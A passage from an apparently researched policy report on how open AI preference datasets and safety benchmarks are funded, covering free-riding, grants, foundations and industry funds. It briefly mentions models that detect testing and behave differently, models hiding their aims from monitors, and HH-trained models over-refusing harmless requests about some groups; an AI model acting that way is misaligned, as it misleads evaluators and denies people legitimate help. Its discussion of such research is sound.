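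The organisers could not tell volunteers what to do, however. So many volunteers wanted to write opening prompts that the organisers had to use a lottery to choose which ones would continue. Of the 66,497 conversations, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt, and only 10,968 were complete. The organisers awarded more points for harder tasks, ranked contributors on public leaderboards, and kept a "Trollboard" to help moderators find misbehaving users. Even so, a few very active users supplied a large share of the data.

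Wang and colleagues compare nine general-purpose preference datasets from 2022 to 2025, of which only OpenAssistant is a volunteer project. Volunteers still contribute by voting on public sites such as Chatbot Arena and compar:IA, where they get to use the chatbots. Such sites may be easier to sustain than projects that ask people to write and label messages for the common good.

### Errors, disagreement and narrow samples

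People often disagree about which of two answers is better. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons, where chance would have given 50%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Clearer questions may raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), agreement was 62% when raters gave one overall judgement, but 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately.

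If every pair had one right answer and raters made mistakes independently, agreement of 63% would mean that each rater was right about three-quarters of the time. A majority vote of three raters would then be right about 85% of the time. Using three raters instead of one triples the wage bill, but if wages are a tenth of the total cost, as in Anthropic's red-teaming, the total rises by only 20%.

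NVIDIA reports much higher agreement for HelpSteer3, 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it calculated this after removing the judgements that differed most. If five raters chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest judgements would give perfect agreement even though the choices were random. NVIDIA's recruitment and training probably did improve quality, but this number doesn't measure by how much.

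Raters can also disagree because their values differ, and a majority vote then discards information, so it matters who the raters are. Of the 115 red-teamers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, 82% were white and two-thirds had a degree. OpenAssistant's survey respondents were overwhelmingly men. A few contributors can also produce most of a dataset. About 50 of Anthropic's roughly 300 red-teamers made some 80% of the attacks. Some workers, who earned more by finishing faster, reused a template with a few words changed.

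The most thorough outside check of HH came more than two years after its release. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness data, a tenth of the portion they studied, to assess the answers labelled as better. Only 11.8% of these answers were acceptable, meaning the model refused the harmful request or explained the problem with it. In 44.5% the model failed, for example by repeating the question, and in 43.7% the answer was harmful but less so than the alternative. Small models the team trained on HH were also more likely to refuse harmless requests about some demographic groups than about others.

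Part of the problem is what Anthropic wanted the data for. Its workers chose the worse answer at each turn, and the conversation continued from there, which helped Anthropic explore bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues warned that this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour and advised others to collect data differently. A free dataset is designed for its maker's purposes, and many users may not read the warnings.

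UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons rated by OpenAI's GPT-4, has broader coverage and costs less than human ratings, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses a mixture of open datasets with about 796,000 comparisons. Sets rated by GPT-4 make up 45% of the mixture, and sets based on human judgements, including HH and the original HelpSteer, make up 34%.

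AI-rated data can train good reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models averaged 68.8 points across seven tests when trained on the AI-rated UltraFeedback, 61.7 when trained on the original, human-rated HelpSteer, and 44.8 when trained on HH's harmlessness and red-team data. UltraFeedback is also much larger than HelpSteer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using AI instead of human ratings. Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers, and that at least one popular test of reward models is biased towards models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

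AI raters also agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on almost 80% of 300 comparisons, while AI raters agreed on more than 90%. AI raters matched people about as often as people matched each other, and in one case 90% of the time, which suggests that they predict common preferences well. They may be worse at representing minority views. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested all leaned towards the same secular, individualist values when answering in English, and those values matched only 41% of people's preferences. A shared bias like this would make AI raters agree with each other even when they misjudge what people prefer.

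Cheap AI ratings have made preference data more plentiful, but human judgement is still scarce. AI-rated data can also be less open than it looks, since OpenAI's terms may restrict commercial use of data rated by GPT-4.

### Reuse without payment

By late 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited HH and developers had used it to train more than 200 models, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. Researchers still use it despite its flaws. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also relies on it. Romanian and European public money funded the latter study, which used data that Anthropic had paid for.

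Copies make it harder to pay a dataset's makers in proportion to its use. India's government AI portal, AIKosh, lists a copy of HH under HH's MIT licence in *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, with three recorded downloads in August 2026. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stopped their search of Hugging Face after 100 results, partly because so many later results duplicated earlier ones.

Some heavy users of open data also contribute to it. NVIDIA built HelpSteer3 on other people's open prompts and released its own annotations. Meta's researchers used PRISM in their experiments before releasing a dataset almost nine times as large. Anthropic credited open data from other groups in its early work.

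Other users keep their improvements to themselves. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues deleted about 100 copyright-related prompts from his own copy of HarmBench, an open red-team benchmark, because he thought the labels were wrong. Interviewees also complained that two widely used sets, AdvBench and BeaverTails, contained many near-duplicates, but some reused the sets anyway to compare their results with earlier papers. Each user may find it easier to work around a known fault than to repair it for everyone.

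The best-funded developers also keep buying data that they don't publish. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data in 2025, even though they had access to the strongest models. *CAPO* mentions another example, unreleased multilingual data. Nobody outside these organisations knows how much data they hold, so outsiders can't reliably compare how much a developer uses from public sources with how much it contributes.

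Heavy reuse does not by itself show that free-riding has reduced supply. A doctoral student who downloads HH could never have paid $600,000 to make something similar, so no funding is lost, and the student's work is one of the benefits of releasing the data. Free-riding reduces supply when the user could have paid, as with a large developer that waits for a competitor's release. The reuse figures show that the benefits spread well beyond the company that paid, as the theory assumes, but not how many more datasets there would be if everyone who benefited had contributed.

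Open-source software is a useful comparison because economists have studied it for longer. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source code once would cost about $4 billion, but that companies would spend $8.8 trillion if each had to replace the code it uses. About 5% of the programmers created 96% of that larger value. A public good can evidently grow very large even though most users contribute nothing, as long as a few people or companies have reasons to produce it.

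Datasets may be harder to sustain in this way. A company that fixes open-source software has a selfish reason to share the fix, because otherwise it must redo the work for each new version. Most preference datasets have no new versions, so a user who deletes the bad items gains nothing by telling anyone. Relying on a few contributors also causes a different problem for preference data, because 20 people can write a program that works well for everyone, but their preferences may not represent anyone else's. At one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 workers had supplied some 80% of the HH data.

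### Why companies publish anyway

If every company simply waited for others to pay, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Meta would have released nothing. The main reply to the free-riding story is that a company may make a dataset for its own use and then gain something by publishing it. Let R be what the company gains in reputation and recruitment, and S what it gains by influencing standards. Let K be the cost of preparing the data for release, and L the loss from helping competitors or attracting bad publicity. The company publishes if

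R + S > K + L

The cost of making the dataset doesn't affect the company's decision, because the company has already spent that money. The benefit to other users doesn't affect it either. Suppose a dataset cost $600,000 to make and would be worth $2 million to others, while R + S is $40,000 and K + L is $60,000. The company keeps the dataset private, although a payment of just over $20,000 would make releasing it worthwhile.

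Companies may release data to attract researchers, many of whom want to publish their work and build on it in public, but the effect on recruitment is hard to measure. Influence is better documented. Chehbouni and colleagues describe HH as the first open dataset to turn helpfulness and harmlessness into training objectives, which Google and Meta have since adopted for their own models. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who reuse a red-team dataset usually keep its definition of harm and rarely question it. A company that publishes early can therefore shape how others define safety. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to release data, because it sells the chips people use to train models.

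Anthropic explained the releases partly in terms of the public good. Bai and colleagues argued that researchers need shared data to check each other's results, and that safety could suffer across the industry if companies treated alignment data as a commercial advantage. Ganguli and colleagues added that few others could afford to collect such red-team data. They also gave a reason not to publish, which was that critics could pick out the worst answers and embarrass the company. Companies rarely announce selfish motives, so these statements don't show which considerations mattered most.

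This reply explains why some open data exist, but not why there would be enough. Companies make the data they need, so they may make none for a language or hazard that matters little to their business. They can also publish old data while keeping newer data private. Bai and colleagues themselves suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a high-quality preference dataset, with a wider range of people deciding what went into it.

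### The hazard of publishing attacks

Records of successful attacks help developers find weaknesses and researchers build filters. They can also help people who want to misuse a model, by exposing weaknesses that remain or providing material to train a harmful one. Bai and colleagues wrote that this kind of objection did not apply to alignment data. A few months later, Ganguli and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, acknowledged that their red-team data could be used to train harmful models.

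They released the data anyway, after consulting academics and people from three other companies, most of whom thought publication would help on balance. They regretted having to make the decision "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. A company's private interest is a poor guide to whether it should publish attacks, because it may bear little of the harm if someone misuses them and receives little of the benefit when others use them well.

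Staged access is a compromise in which the makers give the records first to the affected developers and government institutes, then to approved researchers, and finally to everyone once the weaknesses are fixed. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did part of this.

The value of delaying publication depends on how quickly the danger fades compared with the benefit. Suppose the records' value to researchers halves every year, while their value to attackers halves every three months as developers fix the weaknesses. Waiting a year would lose half the public benefit but avoid about 94% of the harm. If both faded at the same rate, waiting would reduce them equally, which publishing less data could also do.

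During the delay, the records are a club good, available only to those who pay for access. This gives developers a reason to pay but can shut out people who would have produced the next dataset. Academics helped make 73 of the 107 red-team projects that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found, and most academics could not pay as much as a developer. Free access for approved researchers would keep academics involved while developers paid, though someone would still have to pay for vetting the researchers.

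## Grants from governments and foundations

Governments and foundations can pay for data on the languages and hazards that companies neglect, because they don't need to earn money from a dataset. Governments raise the money through taxes, which people can't avoid by waiting for others to pay, while foundations depend on voluntary donations. Both mostly use grants, a form of push funding.

### The steps of a grant

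In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes each step. The call opened on 30 July and closed six weeks later. Applicants outlined the problem and the deliverables in up to 500 words each, and the budget in up to 200. UK AISI scored these outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an adviser at the institute. A panel that excluded this adviser judged the proposals.

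Successful teams sign a funding agreement and usually start within two weeks. UK AISI pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. It also checks a final report against the outcomes they promised. Paying in arrears protects taxpayers if a project stalls, but the team must cover each month's wages upfront, which a university can do more easily than a small nonprofit. UK AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

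A funder that wants an open and well-maintained benchmark can ask for it at every step:

| Step | To secure openness | To secure upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Announce that outputs need an open licence, except where release would be dangerous | Invite bids to maintain old tests as well as to build new ones |
| Application | Ask which items the team will publish, when and under what licence | Ask who will maintain the test, and for a repair budget |
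| Review | Score the release plan | Score the team's record of maintaining earlier work |
| Award | Write the licence and release date into the agreement | Set aside money for the years after release |
| Reporting | Inspect a sample of the data before release | Have an outsider run the code |
| Release | Hold back the last payment until the output is online | Pay yearly while the test still works, and agree when to retire it |

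The grant agreement matters most, because a funder has little influence over what the team does next once it has paid. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that grantees own what they produce and that the funders get a free licence to use it and pass it on. The licence could let government testers share a benchmark after its makers lose interest, but it does not oblige anyone to publish it. Restrictions on publication depend on the project and on which funder pays for it. When an applicant asked how the public would get access to the results, UK AISI pointed to its criterion of practical use and named no specific measures.

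The terms offer less for upkeep. UK AISI recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if it funds them directly, and teams must finish all funded work within the agreed period. They can request more money but may not get it. A team that releases a benchmark in its final month therefore runs out of money just as other people start using the benchmark. A follow-up grant may also be hard to win, because replacing worn-out test items is an incremental improvement and the innovation criterion is that proposals "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work".

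### What the Alignment Project funded

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. The £27 million fund averages £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funds.

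The project supports alignment research of all kinds, so datasets and tests compete with theory for funding. The announcement does not include the number of the 60 projects that will release datasets or tests. Neither is the main aim of the three projects it features. One is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily, another applies the economics of incentives to AI, and the third aims to make the results of training more predictable.

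At least one grantee, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, plans to release its benchmarks, datasets and code as open source. The institute will use its grant to employ five researchers full time for two years. They will study models that detect when they are being tested and then behave differently, which can make a safety score a poor guide to behavior in ordinary use. Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the three project leaders, was first author on the LLMail-Inject dataset paper.

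UK AISI had planned to tell applicants the outcome in November 2025. The UK government announced the winners on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the call, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A two-year project that started then would finish about two and a half years after the call, when the leading models would be several generations newer.

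The February announcement also promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The plan had changed within six months, even though people often see governments as steady funders. A benchmark team counting on the second round to cover its renewal costs would have needed another source of money.

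OpenAI's contribution raises the question of capture. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its money does not influence selection and only funds more of the projects reviewers had already vetted. This is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI joined late. But the project's rules let each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and Anthropic and Amazon were in the coalition from the start. Nothing suggests that either used this power to block a project. A public fund could still remove the doubt by accepting developers' money without giving them a vote.

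### Building and buying tests directly

UK AISI also makes smaller grants. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The application process should take roughly two months, with two to four weeks for a first answer, about two weeks to refine the proposal and up to four weeks for a decision. An earlier scheme supports 20 projects on how society can withstand failures and misuse of AI, including work on sharing AI models securely and on preventing AI from using images to work out people's locations.

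A government can also employ people to make public goods directly. UK AISI did this with Inspect, a free, open-source program for running evaluations. A user supplies the test items, specifies how the model should attempt them and which tools it may use, and chooses how to score the answers. The same code can then test many models. Teams that build benchmarks on Inspect don't have to write this software themselves, so their benchmarks cost less to make.

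Paying salaries may also keep software maintained better than grants do. UK AISI uses Inspect in its own work, so it has a reason to fix it. Inspect Evals, the collection of tests built on Inspect, had only short-term funding, and its maintenance fell behind. The weakness of public production is its dependence on one institution's budget and priorities.

Other governments have spent similar or smaller amounts. In 2024 Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, which covers far more than datasets and tests. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation launched a $20 million programme on safe machine-learning systems, partly with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The European Commission invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on evaluations. Because the Commission is buying services under contract rather than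 giving a grant, it has more control and can specify exactly the test it needs to enforce its laws, but it may have good reason to keep that test secret.

### Coefficient Giving's money for benchmarks

The most important foundation in this area is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In November 2023 it asked for proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. It later made a broader request on measuring dangerous capabilities, which closed in April 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*.

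The second request had five requirements for a new benchmark. It had to concern a capability that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as attacking computer systems or evading human oversight. It had to test agents that pursue a goal over many steps. High scores had to correspond to real ability. The tasks had to be hard enough to resist saturation, which probably meant tasks that take leading experts days. The team also had to follow good scientific practice, for example by keeping a representative set of items private and measuring whether models did better on the public ones. Coefficient also preferred graded scores to pass/fail marks and encouraged teams to use Inspect.

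These requirements address several faults of existing safety benchmarks, but neither they nor the optional criteria cover who will maintain the test. Harder items delay saturation, but someone still has to keep the software running. Coefficient offered money for related work, such as converting good existing evaluations to run on Inspect, so an applicant could have proposed some repairs as part of that work.

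Two earlier grants produced benchmarks that governments have used. Cybench, from Stanford University, consists of cybersecurity challenges, the hardest of which take people days. LAB-Bench tests skills used in biological research. The British and American government institutes ran both benchmarks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. Government use is better evidence of usefulness than a citation count, although these examples come from the funder's own list of successes. Benchmarks can also quickly become less useful as models improve. By the time of the second request, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that testers used.

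The request offered "substantial funding" but gave no total. For comparison, King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) reports a £300,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for work on detecting biased, deceptive or harmful behaviour. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers helped to set up, gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in one round, an average of at least $450,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Transformer, a news site that gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, estimates in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that the foundation gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is three times as much, though its grants can run for two years.

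Coefficient asks less of applicants than the British government does. It suggests spending an hour on the first form and two to six hours on a full proposal, and it aims to respond to each within about three weeks. Its staff then investigate promising proposals before deciding. Applying takes so little time that a small team can reasonably try even if it expects to be rejected.

The drawback is that one foundation's interests shape what gets built. A benchmark for bad advice about weight-loss drugs, or a preference dataset in an underrepresented language, would not have met the requirements. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that philanthropic funding for AI safety is concentrated in the foundation and its main donor, Good Ventures. It also admits that the foundation had been slow to expand technical work, and welcomes other funders who could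 correct the foundation's blind spots.

Many Good Ventures grantees want less than half their income to come from any one source, so a gift from another donor can draw a kind of match. If a grantee lets Good Ventures provide at most a share s of its budget, each outside dollar lets Good Ventures give up to s/(1 − s) dollars more. That is a dollar if the limit is one-half and 50 cents if it is one-third. The match increases total spending on safety only if Good Ventures would otherwise have kept the money or spent it outside safety. If Good Ventures would have given the money to another safety project, the match only changes which project receives it.

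Much more philanthropic money may be on the way. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion and promised $25 billion for health and for making society resilient to AI. One-thousandth of that $25 billion would be $25 million, or about 70% of the Alignment Project's funding. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

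Neither pledge reserves a sum for open datasets or benchmarks, so the amounts are a poor guide to how many more will be produced. These donors are also less independent than a government because their ability to give depends on a developer's share price, which a bad safety test result could lower.

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, an essay by a member of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that safety funders have been far too conservative and proposes spending large sums quickly by paying in stages. A team would first get about $5 million to show that its method improves as spending rises. If the evidence met a condition agreed in advance, the funder would give $14 million and later $108 million, and the team would have to publish enough detail for others to copy the work. One reader objected that a team could learn to raise the agreed measure without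 making anything safer, a problem benchmarks also have.

A benchmark funder could use the same structure with much smaller amounts. The first payment would cover building the test. Each later payment would depend on an outside audit of the test's errors and on whether the test still distinguishes the leading models from one another.

### How well grants choose and what they add

Nobody has run a good study of grants for safety benchmarks, and most evidence on research grants comes from American biomedicine. Li and Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015) examined more than 130,000 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health. Projects with review scores one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations and produced 7% fewer publications, even after adjusting for the applicants' past records. Reviewers can evidently predict, to some extent, which projects will do well.

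Grant reviewers are better at rejecting weak applications than at ranking the best ones. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the NIH data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* and found that, among projects with scores in the top fifth, the scores identified the most productive ones only slightly better than chance. If the same is true of AI grants, UK AISI's reviewers probably had good reasons for most of their cuts from 800 applications to 101, but choosing 60 of those 101 may have involved much more luck.

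Reviewers may also be too cautious. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to 142 experts and found that more novel proposals tended to get lower scores. A similar bias could make unusual ways of testing AI harder to fund. It is less of a threat to proposals to maintain existing datasets and evaluations, which are seldom novel, but criteria that reward originality still put them at a disadvantage.

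A grant to a good project may achieve little if the project would have gone ahead without it. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared scientists whose NIH applications had scored just above and just below the funding cut-off. The two groups should have been about equally promising, so any later difference was probably due to the money. A standard research grant led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

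Howell used a similar comparison for small energy companies in *Financing Innovation* (2017) and found a larger effect. An early grant of about $150,000 from the US Department of Energy raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Her evidence suggests that the money helped because companies used it to build and test prototypes. Benchmark makers may be more like these companies than like established biomedical scientists, because they have few other sources of money and could use a working pilot to show later funders what the finished test could do. However, venture capitalists expect a profit, which an open benchmark is unlikely to provide.

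The length of a grant may matter as much as its size. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared NIH-funded scientists with similarly accomplished ones funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that gives researchers long-term support and tolerates early failure. The charity's scientists produced far more highly cited papers and more papers that attracted little notice. The charity chose whom to support, so the comparison may partly reflect its skill in choosing. The result still supports longer grants for experimental alignment tests, some of which a funder should expect to fail.

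Applying also takes time. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants spent two working days on an outline, and each of the 101 on the shortlist spent 20 more on a full proposal, the total would be about 3,600 days, or 16 years of one person's work. At £400 a day, this would cost £1.4 million, around 5% of the fund. That is tolerable for grants averaging £450,000, but a similar process for £20,000 of annual repairs could easily cost more than the repairs.

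### Whether public money displaces private money

A public grant adds less than its full amount to funding if private donors respond by giving less. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proves that the drop in donations can cancel the grant exactly. The proof assumes that donors care only about the total amount of the public good and their own consumption. If a government taxes people who already give, takes no more from any of them than they were giving, and spends the money on the same good, each donor cuts their gift by the amount of the tax. The total does not change, a finding economists call the neutrality result.

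In the earlier example of ten developers, voluntary giving to a benchmark stops at $1 million. Suppose each developer gives $100,000, and the government then taxes each one $50,000 and grants the resulting $500,000 to the benchmark. The tax does not change what one more dollar of funding is worth to a developer, so giving still stops when total funding, including the grant, reaches $1 million. Each developer therefore cuts its gift to $50,000, and the benchmark receives no more than it did before the grant.

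A larger grant does increase total funding. If the government taxes each developer $1 million and spends the $10 million on the benchmark, private giving falls to zero but the budget rises by $9 million to the optimum. In the general model, taxing people who gave nothing also raises the total, because the tax does not make existing donors poorer, so they cut their giving by less than the grant. Taxing non-donors would make no difference in this example, because a developer's wealth does not affect how much it wants to spend on the benchmark.

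Real donors are less calculating. *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. In laboratory experiments, an extra dollar of government money reduced private giving by 64 cents on average, while in studies of actual donations it was associated with a rise of 6 cents. The experiments isolate the grant's effect better, but they leave out ways a grant can attract donors, such as showing that somebody has checked a charity's work.

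When government grants displace private donations, charities themselves may cause much of the drop. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), Andreoni and Payne studied American charities and estimated that a dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents, almost entirely because the charities put less effort into fundraising. A funder can require a grantee to keep looking for other support, but a benchmark team would then spend more of its time on fundraising.

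This evidence concerns individuals giving to charities, and companies may behave more like the selfish donors in the theory. A developer that funds a benchmark for commercial reasons has no reason to continue if the government will pay instead. Displacement should therefore be greatest for tests that developers already fund, and smallest for tests of languages and hazards that no developer covers. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not otherwise happen. This is the right condition, but it is hard to check because every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it.

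### What governments should build, fund or leave alone

Governments can build a test themselves, hire experts to build it with them, give a grant to an independent team, or leave the work to developers. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose nine criteria for choosing among these options in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* The criteria include the expertise that the risk and the testing method require, the need for secret information, the level of access to the model, the cost and the urgency. They also include whether the builder has an incentive to prevent the harm, and how easily an outsider can verify that the test works.

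The paper applies the criteria in two steps. The first removes anyone who could not build the test, for example because they lack a security clearance. The second compares the remaining candidates on speed, independence and whether a public body would notice if they did the job badly. Three worked examples give different amounts of the work to government:

| Evaluation | Deciding features | Recommended builder |
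|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, tested with deep access to the model | Possibly classified information, rare skills, severe harm | Government institutes |
| Whether a model's unclassified help makes people better at tasks relevant to biological weapons | Rare skills and severe harm, but little need for secrecy or special access | Several independent teams with grants, and perhaps developers under a legal duty |
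| Whether outsiders can get a model to help with cyberattacks | Skills available inside and outside government, severe harm | Same as above |

Grants suit most of the open resources covered here. Collecting preferences in more languages requires no secrets or special access to a model, and other researchers can check the data, so a grant would suit it well, as would a public website like the French government's compar:IA. The choice is less clear for records of attacks that still work, since a government can keep them safe but academics need them to develop defences. Developers can build cheap, routine tests themselves if someone else can verify the results.

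The criteria cover who should build a test, but a different organization may be better suited to maintaining it. A university team might be the best at inventing a benchmark but lose interest after publishing the paper. A government institute that has to test each new model would keep using the benchmark. One sensible arrangement is for a grant to pay for the first edition and for the institute to then maintain it, with the right to commission new items.

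Relying on one institute is risky because governments change their minds about what is worth measuring. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A benchmark on discrimination that depended on the institute would have needed a new sponsor. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that public institutes could become a single point of failure if they lose funding, and recommend supporting a range of independent evaluators.

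Foundations can act faster than governments and pay for tests that a government finds politically awkward, though they have blind spots of their own. Governments can raise more money without asking the companies being tested, and can keep people on salary to maintain what they build. The Alignment Project's lack of a second round suggests that long-term maintenance depends more on permanent staff and multi-year budgets than on government grants as such. For a benchmark that needs new items every year, a five-year agreement for £100,000 a year could therefore be worth more than £500,000 at the start.

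## Direct payments, pooled funds and levies from AI developers

When a government funds a benchmark, taxpayers pay for a test that developers use more directly than anyone else. Developers could pay instead, whether individually, through a voluntary pooled fund, or through a compulsory levy. These three options differ mainly in how well they deal with free-riding.

### Buying tests separately

In July 2024 Anthropic offered grants to outside organisations that could find better ways to measure advanced AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) reported. Anthropic wanted tests for serious dangers, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help someone make biological weapons. It also wanted tools that let subject-matter experts build evaluations without writing code.

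The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* reports that successful applicants would build a pilot over a few weeks. If the pilot worked, Anthropic would either pay to expand it or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Such letters are usually not binding, so the second option was a weak form of pull funding.

Makers could distribute or sell their evaluations to governments, researchers and other developers, but were not required to. The Stack found it unclear how Anthropic itself would share the evaluations it paid for. Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of the projects it funded, so outsiders can't tell how many evaluations the programme produced or how many are open.

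Separate purchases avoid free-riding if each buyer keeps its test to itself, but they waste money. In the earlier example, each of the ten developers would spend $1 million on a private test. Their combined $10 million would be the right total for one shared benchmark, but each would have only a $1 million test and would lose about $2.3 million in benefits compared with sharing. The loss would be smaller if the ten tests covered different hazards and their owners exchanged them.

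Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published commitments requires a company to pay for a test that others can use, although the six auditors will probably need many of the same tests. To protect their independence, the AI Evaluator Forum, in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks embedded evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

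### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. That October they announced the AI Safety Fund with four philanthropic backers: the technology investors Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) put the initial commitments at more than $10 million and said the founders expected other partners to add to them. Two years later the total was $12 million, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

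In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients it had invited to apply. In the second, it gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, two of the 11 projects will produce benchmarks and two others will produce evaluations of AI agents. The rest include tools for detecting dangerous proteins and for monitoring models that may be hiding their aims.

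The terms of the second round were fairly good for openness. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity preferred open-source licences and asked applicants to justify any limits on access. It also stated that critics of the fund's donors could win grants. The one-year limit on projects was less helpful for upkeep. Proposals were due by 20 January 2025 and the awards came that November, so a team might have waited ten months to start a one-year project.

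The best-known results are not fully open, for good reason. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, which safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can access. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models help with bacterial weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that this benchmark was complete but awaiting a review of the risks of releasing it, and the annual report gave the same status that December.

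The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee that included company experts. In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. Member companies pay for the Forum through fees and have representatives on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Developers therefore gained much more direct control of a fund that supports tests of their own models.

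The two rounds leave at most about $2.8 million, which the Frontier Model Forum plans to spend on narrow projects on urgent obstacles in safety research. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page announces no new contributions. Amazon and Meta are also on the Forum's board, but the annual report lists only the four founding companies as corporate supporters of the fund. This looks like free-riding, although both companies joined the Forum after the fund began, and their fees may help cover the fund's running costs.

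The amounts are tiny for companies of this size. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that the leading developers' capital spending in 2025 ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. If those are yearly figures, the company at the top of the range spends $12 million in just over an hour. OpenAI's later contribution to the British government's Alignment Project was more than half as large as the entire AI Safety Fund.

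In laboratory games, people often give generously at first and then cut back. The AI Safety Fund's history is consistent with that pattern, but it is only one case, and companies may have decided to spend their safety money elsewhere. Either way, a benchmark that needs new items every year could not have relied on the fund.

### Membership fees

MLCommons, the consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that runs AILuminate, has steadier funding because its company members pay regular fees. Members also contribute staff time to the working groups that design its benchmarks.

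Member companies can influence the benchmark and learn early how it will work. A company that doesn't join can still read the published grades, but it gets neither of these benefits. The economist Mancur Olson called such rewards selective incentives in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and argued that large groups rarely provide public goods without them.

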